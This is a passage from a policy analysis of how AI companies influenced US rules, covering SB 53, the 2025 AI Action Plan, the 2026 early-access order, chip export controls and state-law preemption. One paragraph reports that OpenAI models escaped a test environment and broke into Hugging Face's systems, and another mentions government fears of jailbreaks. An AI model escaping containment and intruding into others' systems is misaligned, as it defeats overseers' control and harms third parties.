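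Anthropic argued that without the law, developers would have "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes as competition grew. But the law could also weaken the content of the frameworks, because a developer is liable for breaking its own commitments and takes less legal risk if they are vague. Outside audits would make vague wording easier to expose, which is one reason the Illinois clause may prove more important than its narrow scope suggests.

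Some duties give the state information that companies did not routinely hand over before. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The office also receives incident reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The analysis also notes that outside evaluators have no protection if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Employees in safety roles are protected even before any harm occurs, but only if the danger they report is catastrophic or the company has broken the law.

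In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had counted a loss of control that damaged property as a reportable incident. That wording might have covered the break-in, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

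## Company comments, the 2025 AI Action Plan and the 2026 order on early access to models

In early 2025, while California and New York were negotiating over their bills, the Trump administration asked companies and the public what its federal AI Action Plan should contain, and received 10,068 responses. The plan, published in July, matched much of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had requested, although the administration already favoured many of the same measures. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

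### How the request for comments worked

On 23 January 2025 Trump gave officials 180 days to write the AI Action Plan. The White House's science office asked for comments on 6 February and accepted them until 15 March. The government published them on 24 April, according to *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard study of the comments.

In a federal request of this kind, an agency publishes a notice that describes the subject and sets a deadline. Anyone can reply, with a few lines or a long policy paper, and the agency usually posts the replies online. One respondent to the Action Plan request wrote, "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" Because the request came before any draft, officials did not have to explain to commenters whose advice they followed.

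### What three companies asked for and what the plan said

The AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, makes recommendations to federal agencies. It has no legal force of its own, but Tech Policy Press reported that three executive orders accompanied it. The orders covered faster data centre construction, exports of American AI, and what the administration saw as ideological bias in AI systems.

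The table compares the companies' main requests with the plan. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) gives the plan's section headings. OpenAI and Google also asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, and Anthropic asked for stricter controls on chip exports.

| Subject | Company requests, March 2025 | Plan, July 2025 | Other support or existing policy |
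|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and permits | All three wanted more electricity and faster permits. Anthropic proposed 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027 | A stronger grid and faster permits for data centres and chip factories | Many commenters agreed, and Trump had declared an energy emergency in January |
| Government adoption | All three wanted agencies to buy and use AI more quickly | Faster adoption across government, including the military | Microsoft and Amazon agreed, and the White House told agencies in April to speed up |
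| Copyright | OpenAI and Google wanted to keep training on protected works legal | No provision | The administration was sympathetic, but many artists objected |
| Testing for national-security risks | Anthropic wanted required tests, and OpenAI a voluntary partnership with the government | Government evaluations, with no duty on developers to take part | The AI Safety Institute already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
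| Open models | Anthropic wanted formal limits on powerful models outside allied countries | Encouragement for open models | Meta and IBM had made the strongest case for openness |

The plan matches the companies' comments most closely on energy, but this is poor evidence of their influence. Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, weeks before any of the companies submitted comments. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the plan also went beyond what commenters had suggested, partly by proposing to relax environmental rules. The plan's support for government adoption of AI is also poor evidence of influence. All three companies sell AI to public bodies and had an interest in the policy, but so did their competitors, and the administration was already pursuing it.

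OpenAI and Google based their copyright request on fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some uses of protected work without the owner's permission. ITPro's *Does the US AI Action Plan add up* reports that the administration supported developers' right to train models on this basis, though the courts had not settled the question. The plan itself does not mention the request, which had also provoked an organised reaction. In a study of public comments on AI submitted in response to many federal requests for comment, Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, one from an artist and one from the owner of a small animation business. Both accuse OpenAI and Google of demanding "special carve outs in copyright law".

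A company's comment could have mattered most on testing, because few large companies said much about safety. Anthropic asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which survived as CAISI, and the plan gave the government a continuing role in evaluating frontier models. Anthropic also wrote that if AI systems posed critical national-security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks", but the plan left testing voluntary, which is closer to OpenAI's proposal. The government therefore adopted part of what Anthropic asked for, but no official has said that its comment was the reason.

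The plan took the same position on open models as Meta and IBM. Meta had argued that export controls on model weights would weaken the United States and help China. IBM's chief executive later praised the plan for prioritizing open innovation, according to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit.

Axios (2025) called the plan the AI industry's "dream". The co-directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that "Big Tech interests" had written it. More than 90 organisations, including labour unions and consumer groups, had published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before. The critics are right that the plan suited large companies, but the comparison doesn't support the claim that they wrote it. The companies disagreed with one another about open models and compulsory tests, so no single plan could have satisfied them all. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group,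 a business association, complained that the accompanying order on ideological bias was ambiguous.

### What the 10,068 responses contained

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka finished their study in June 2025, a month before the plan appeared, so they compared the industry's comments with civil society's but could not compare either with the plan. They read 45 responses closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital firms, six from industry associations, three from companies in other industries and 11 from universities, professional bodies and advocacy groups.

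They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to label every response with the type of respondent and up to two of six "worldviews". "Accelerationists", for example, want rapid development with few rules, while "safety advocates" prioritize preventing catastrophes. In a preliminary comparison, Gemini's labels matched those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about 99% of the time for type of respondent and about 85% of the time for worldview.

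The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, which left 9,583. Only 16 of these came from large technology companies, and 249 came from smaller technology companies and investors. The researchers put the other 9,318 in the civil society group.

Carvão and colleagues found that the industry mostly emphasised American leadership, national security and light regulation, but was divided. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were among the accelerationists. Older suppliers of business software, such as IBM and Microsoft, talked more about trust and documentation, though they preferred voluntary measures. Anthropic was the most vocal safety advocate. Venture capital firms pushed hardest against regulation, and one, True Ventures, called required assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups".

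Civil society groups more often wanted rights that people could enforce. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally enforceable bias audits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted public notice and comment on government uses of AI. Another 463 comments offered little policy detail but expressed deep opposition to how AI was developing. Many described training on copyrighted work as theft.

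The close reading is more informative than the totals. The automated count used civil society as a catch-all category that included individuals, governments, trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Agreement between two language models doesn't prove that either classified a comment correctly. People also chose whether to respond, and some took part in organised campaigns, so the collection cannot be the "representative snapshot" of American opinion that the study describes.

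Large technology companies submitted less than 0.2% of the substantive comments. If officials had followed the majority, the plan would have contained much more about copyright and restraint. They evidently gave some arguments more weight than others, either because of who made them or because the administration already agreed with them.

### Who supplied the evidence

A company might influence officials by controlling the technical information they see, even if its policy requests fail. Scholars call this information capture. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in public comments on AI.

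The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 requests and proposals from ten federal agencies, using only requests and proposals that led to a government response such as a report or guidance. They excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, along with duplicates and files they could not process, which left 2,664. They measured evidence by counting the sources each comment cited. A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers sorted them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

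The table gives the results relative to businesses, for comments of equal length. Businesses cited about four sources in a typical comment.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | No clear difference | 3.3 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times | No clear difference |
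| Universities | 2.4 times | 8.2 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. About half of their comments cited their own work, and they were no more likely to do this than other groups. Across all types of commenter, 38 organisations made 55% of these self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

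The researchers call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they drew on many kinds of evidence, which could keep more policy options open. They call businesses "issue advocates", who argue for a particular policy. The researchers conclude that public comments alone provide little evidence of information capture.

That conclusion is reasonable for citations, but it tells us little about influence, because the study did not examine whether officials read or used the evidence. A frontier developer can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials may value that information more than a list of articles. The label "honest broker" is generous, since an advocacy group can cite many sources that all support its own position. The trade associations' heavy use of legal sources suggests that firms describe their experience and leave the legal case to their associations.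 If so, a study of companies' comments alone would miss part of their lobbying.

### How a 90-day preview became a 30-day one

The 2026 order on early access came about much more quickly, and the White House did not seek public comment on a draft. After Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April, officials drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily let the government examine such models before release. The White House shared the draft with companies on 19 May and invited several of their leaders to a signing two days later, but cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start.

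Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026), but others in the industry did not want the order. Axios reported in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, who had recently left his job as Trump's AI adviser, all spoke with the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks raised the concern that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime, slow American companies and give China the lead, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

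Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June. Lennett compared the two texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable changes. The draft let developers give the government access to a model for "up to 90 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the signed order reduced this to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also gave the Secretary of Commerce a formal place in the consultations.

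The evidence that executives delayed the order is unusually strong. The calls came just before the cancellation, an official said Sacks had "derailed it", and Trump's public explanation about keeping ahead of China repeated one of Sacks's arguments. But the officials and other insiders spoke anonymously, and one said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading.

It is less clear who obtained the shorter preview. The White House partly adopted the request for 14 days, but nobody has explained why it chose 30. The objection to licensing changed nothing in the text, because the draft already ruled out a mandatory licence. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice-President Vance, said that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". On the other side, a group in the administration that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted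 the order signed, and the Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the right demanded compulsory tests.

### What the order says

The order applies to a "covered frontier model", which it defines by cyber capabilities instead of a compute threshold. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will use it before the public. The 30-day period ends when the model is released to these partners, so the public may have to wait more than 30 days.

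The text published by the White House states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It sets no penalty for a company that does not take part.

The 2026 order is closer to the voluntary partnership OpenAI had proposed in 2025 than to the required tests Anthropic wanted. But neither company can clearly be credited with the idea, because CAISI had already signed agreements to test models before release, and Frazier, who co-wrote *AI Governance by Phone Call*, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had proposed a similar preview.

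### The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version of the same model with more safeguards. The department used export controls, which can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad and can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone.

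The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that this justified withdrawing the models. The company said the letter gave no specific details, and that the method it had seen demonstrated found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge which side was right about the danger.

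Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process set by Congress that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government can instead block models without that process. The clause in the June order that ruled out licensing does not prevent this, because it limits only that section of the order and does not affect the Commerce Department's export powers.

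The government relaxed the ban in late June for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies that used Mythos. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos or Fable, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic said it would give federal authorities early access to future frontier models, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Some of this was already happening, since the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

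Relations were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Politico reported that Amodei had also resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. This history makes retaliation a plausible motive but doesn't prove it. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a severe critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

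### A voluntary system that companies could hardly refuse

Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to the same critique. The critique argues that a programme is not voluntary if the government punishes companies that decline its requests. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, similarly calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing".

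By the summer of 2026 the government was exercising control similar to the licensing Altman had requested in 2023, but without the statute or published standards he had proposed. His request is a poor explanation for this control, because the administration acted after the release of particular models with advanced cyber capabilities, and OpenAI had long since come to oppose requiring approval before release.

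Officials finished the detailed framework for early access in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it by September, while open-source developers were largely left out. In the autumn the administration refused to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents, despite an agreement they had reached after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Companies that saw the framework early may have had a chance to change it, but outsiders cannot compare its wording with those companies' requests while it remains secret.

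## Opposing requests on chip export controls

Anthropic asked the Trump administration to tighten limits on exports of advanced AI chips, while the chip designer Nvidia asked it to loosen them. In 2025 Nvidia mostly got what it wanted, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, often met President Trump shortly before a decision in the company's favour. In December 2026, amid a scandal over smuggled chips, Congress was close to passing the kind of export law that Nvidia had successfully opposed a year earlier.

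### What the controls restrict

In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Officials feared that China would use the chips to improve its AI and its military. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. By early 2025 the best of these was the H20.

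Some people treat the controls as AI safety policy because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and a government can track and block chips more easily than software or ideas. Limiting chip exports could reduce the number of hostile groups that have models that help make weapons.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) notes that this "diffusion rule" also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule placed few restrictions on close allies, limited how many chips most other countries could buy, and imposed strict controls on adversaries such as China. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

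### Anthropic's case and Nvidia's

Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips he expected the most advanced AI to need. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on 29 April, predicted that powerful AI could arrive by 2027 and would give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage. It quoted the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who had called the chip embargo a constraint. It also cited estimates that American laboratories had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021 and Chinese ones threefold, though a footnote described some of the underlying figures as speculative.

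Anthropic asked the government to keep the diffusion rule in force and to spend more on enforcement. It also asked for a lower limit on the orders that middle-tier countries could place without a licence, which was about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth some $40 million. Another request would have loosened the rule by letting middle-tier countries buy more chips if they had secure data centres and signed agreements to prevent smuggling.

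Nvidia had attacked the rule in January as a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. It said the rule would restrict technology already found in gaming PCs and weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Huang later told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first (Fortune, 2025). But he believed that restrictions had not slowed China's progress, and that Chinese customers would not accept chips Nvidia had deliberately degraded.

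Each company had a commercial interest in its position. Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips in early 2025. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs chips that were in short supply.

The two companies also disagreed about smuggling. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) said smugglers had hidden processors in fake pregnancy bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales", and Fortune carried Anthropic's reply that smuggling was well documented. The pregnancy example was poor, since the article Anthropic cited for it was about ordinary Intel processors. But Anthropic also cited a Singapore prosecution over $390 million of servers, and Huang eventually conceded that smuggling was real.

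OpenAI took a position between the two. In its March 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan, it proposed keeping the diffusion rule's three tiers but admitting more countries to the top one, while still excluding China. That August, Altman told reporters he doubted that export controls would work, because China could build its own chip factories or find other ways around them.

### The withdrawal of the diffusion rule

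The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply and the public comment period ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

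Nvidia had made the first two complaints in January, but so had much of the industry. Associations of chipmakers and toolmakers had also protested to Biden, according to Virtualization Review (2025). Trump was already reversing Biden's AI policies, and Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that a replacement might become part of tariff negotiations. The announcement doesn't credit any company. Nvidia got what it wanted, but the administration would probably have withdrawn the rule even if Nvidia hadn't complained.

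Anthropic did not get its main request. The department issued guidance on how companies could keep chips from being diverted, which addressed one of Anthropic's concerns, but did not include the worldwide licence requirement that Anthropic considered crucial.

### The H20: stopped, then allowed

On 4 April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. Officials had been preparing to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip that month. The White House put the plan on hold after the dinner, according to two sources quoted in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025). Feng and Allyn could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. One source said Nvidia had promised to invest in American data centres, and another blamed delays on staff shortages at the export control office.

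The reprieve soon ended. Nvidia disclosed on 15 April that the government now required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales to China. Anthropic applauded the decision in a filing two weeks later, but there is no evidence that Anthropic caused it. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had publicly called for controls on the H20 in February.

Huang met Trump again on 10 July, this time in the Oval Office. He argued that American chips should be the global standard and that leaving China's market to Chinese firms was a grave mistake, according to two people quoted in a New York Times article that OODA Loop reproduced. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20. Rhodium Group, a research firm, wrote that Nvidia had gone from "chief target to the chief influencer" of American technology controls.

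The timing and the match between request and outcome are good evidence that the meeting mattered. Huang said "I don't think I changed his mind", Windows Central reported, but a chief executive who depends on a president's goodwill has reasons not to claim credit. *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (The Next Platform, 2025) reports that neither side would say officially what they had discussed.

Trade talks with China are the main rival explanation for the H20 decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the decision was part of an agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Huang's argument and the trade deal could both have contributed, since a president who believed the sales did little harm would have been more willing to offer them as a concession.

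The evidence that Huang influenced the price is clearer. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government a share of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. That is an unusually specific admission, although Trump may have embellished the negotiation.

### Permission to sell the H200

The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, and better than anything Chinese companies could make. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it to "approved customers" in China (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*). The US government would take 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

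Huang had discussed export controls with Trump on 3 December, five days before the announcement. He told reporters the same day that Nvidia should offer China "the most competitive chips we can". The decision only partly allowed this, because Nvidia could sell a chip it had not degraded for the Chinese market but not its newer Blackwell chips.

The White House was already considering H200 exports when Huang arrived. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had long argued for selling more American chips to China. Trump had also discussed chip purchases with China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in October. Huang had asked Trump to raise AI chip sales with Xi, but the request caused a fight inside the administration and failed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Senior officials could still block Huang on some questions. The December meeting may have helped Trump decide, but the evidence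 of Huang's influence is weaker than for the H20.

Amodei criticised the decision in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The administration did not change course, but the permission had little effect at first. By May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, Semafor reported, and Chinese firms were increasingly using domestic chips.

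### The removal of the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies fill orders from American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, led the measure, and the Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a provision in the final text is very likely to become law.

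Nvidia said the measure would restrict global competition and was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers of chips. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobbied for it, pointing to long waits for Nvidia's chips. In early December the negotiators left the measure out of the final bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia.

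Huang's 3 December visit to the Capitol probably came too late to make much difference. Sacks had been urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure since September, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). By 19 November White House staff were calling lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and Axios put the measure's chances at "slim to none".

Nvidia's earlier lobbying could still have caused the measure's removal by persuading the White House. Axios reported that Huang had convinced key officials that an American company should serve the Chinese market. But the administration also had its own reasons. It wanted American chips to dominate world markets and, according to Akin, was concerned that the measure would conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* pointed out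 that the House's version of the defence bill had no equivalent provision. Supporters therefore needed House negotiators to agree to the measure, which made it easier to block. White House pressure very likely decided the outcome, and Nvidia probably contributed to that pressure.

### The smuggling scandal and the bills of 2026

Supporters of tighter controls tried again in 2026. In July they got three measures into the next defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*:

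- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.
- The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

In November the press reported a past relationship between Huang and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials suspected the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, and prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting them. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers said the news made the three measures more likely to pass. Huang's closeness to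 Trump added to their concern.

On 16 November the administration tightened the rules. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes a new licence requirement for AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also stopped Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they could not buy. In April 2025, Anthropic had asked for action against both smuggling through third countries and remote access to chips. The scandal is a more likely cause than Anthropic's filing 19 months earlier, though officials may have started drafting the rule before the news broke.

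Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written remarks, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and America should get the most advanced chips first. He did not take a position on any of the pending bills. He also said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Under questioning, he acknowledged publicly for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had boosted profits at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate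 Banking Committee* (2026).

Senator Tim Scott, the committee chairman, had approved adding the bills to the defence bill before the hearing began, so his support did not result from the testimony. By 9 December all three were in the House's final version of the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed it.

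### Public argument and access to the president

Huang's record suggests that access to a president can achieve more than a detailed public argument. Anthropic published its evidence and proposed specific changes, but the administration did the opposite of what the company proposed, first on the diffusion rule and then on the H20 and H200 chips. Export licensing suits personal lobbying because the executive branch can change it without a vote in Congress.

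But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because Nvidia also argued in public and its requests fitted what Sacks and other officials already believed. Microsoft and Amazon have ample access in Washington, and they lost on the GAIN AI Act. Even Huang failed to prevent the April halt on H20 sales or to get permission to sell Blackwell chips. Reporters are also more likely to investigate a meeting that precedes a sudden reversal than one that changes nothing, which makes access look more effective than it is.

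Huang's gains were also easy to undo. A later official could withdraw the licences and rules behind the H20 and H200 decisions, and the defeat of the GAIN AI Act lasted only until the next defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would prevent the president, even one who agreed with Huang, from approving sales of Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

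## The campaign for federal law to override state AI laws

In March 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for federal law to override state AI laws. In May, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of an override also tried and failed to use the 2025 defence bill that Nvidia lobbied over. In December, Trump signed an executive order, but it could not override state laws by itself. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 proposed a narrower override and audits of large developers, but by early December Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws.

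### What the companies asked for

In its comment on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already proposed that year and asked for relief from them. It proposed protecting companies from state rules on "frontier model security" if they volunteered to work with the federal government, for example by letting it test their models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous autumn. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that preemption would "require an act of Congress".

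Fortune (2025) noted that most leading developers, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for similar testing under Biden. They would therefore have given up little in return for the protection.

The table compares the requests with the text that House Republicans released two months later. The wording of the Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and TechNet requests comes from Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the most detailed account of the moratorium's origins.

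| Source of the proposal | State laws it would override | What would apply instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rules on frontier model security, for companies that take part in a federal programme | A "purely voluntary" partnership with the government |
| Google | Rules on frontier AI development | A "unified national framework" focused on national security |
| Meta | Laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" | Not stated in the request |
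| Andreessen Horowitz | Restrictions on model development | A federal law |
| TechNet, a trade group | New laws on developing frontier models | National standards, whose adoption would end the pause |
| House text, May 2025 | Nearly all laws on AI or automated decisions, for ten years | Nothing |

Amazon complained about a "growing patchwork" of rules without explicitly asking for preemption. Microsoft and Anthropic did not raise the subject, although Anthropic belonged to TechNet.

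### Who wrote the moratorium

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on 11 May 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The text would have stopped states and cities from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The committee rejected an amendment to remove the moratorium and approved the bill 30 to 24, along party lines. IAPP reported that the full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, after adding an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties.

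The companies made their requests before the House measure was written. According to The Markup (2025), Guthrie said the measure was needed to resolve a patchwork of state regulation, which was also the companies' reason. But the House text went much further than most of the companies had asked. It covered state laws on hiring software and deepfakes as well as frontier models, and it didn't replace them with a federal rule. TechNet's request came closest because it used the word "moratorium", but TechNet wanted a pause that would end once national standards existed.

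The idea also predated the comments. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. The institute's funders include Google and Amazon, so it isn't entirely independent of the industry. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force floated combining preemption with a strong federal standard. Its co-chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". He nevertheless became one of the moratorium's main defenders in the House, and told NOTUS (*House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI*) that he hoped a federal law would follow in "months, not years".

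People involved in the fight disagreed about who was behind the moratorium. An anonymous technology lobbyist told Obsolete that it was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that larger companies wanted it but thought asking directly would look greedy. A political consultant who was advising the moratorium's opponents, also speaking anonymously, described it as a coordinated effort by technology companies that already faced bills in several states.

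Companies' actions after the text became public are better documented. The Financial Times reported that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium. American Edge, a group that Meta had given tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft had not mentioned preemption in its public comment, so the comments don't fully show what companies wanted.

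The companies and investors very likely helped make preemption a priority for House Republicans, and several of them campaigned for the moratorium. The evidence that any of them supplied the moratorium's wording is weak.

### Why the Senate removed it

Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. But the Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental. Obernolte argued in committee that the moratorium would "safeguard" $500 million for modernising federal computer systems with AI, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). In June, Senator Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium more closely to the budget by requiring states to suspend their AI laws to receive a share of $500 million in new broadband grants. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on whether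 provisions comply with the Byrd rule, accepted this version, which surprised many senators.

Cruz's solution made the moratorium harder for Republicans to support. A state that took the new money and then enforced its AI laws could also lose its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from that programme, but Montana's share equalled 22% of its state budget and New York's only 0.3%. The pressure would therefore have been greatest on small, rural states, many of them Republican, which were less likely to regulate AI. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators objected to the risk to these grants and to losing state AI laws they valued.

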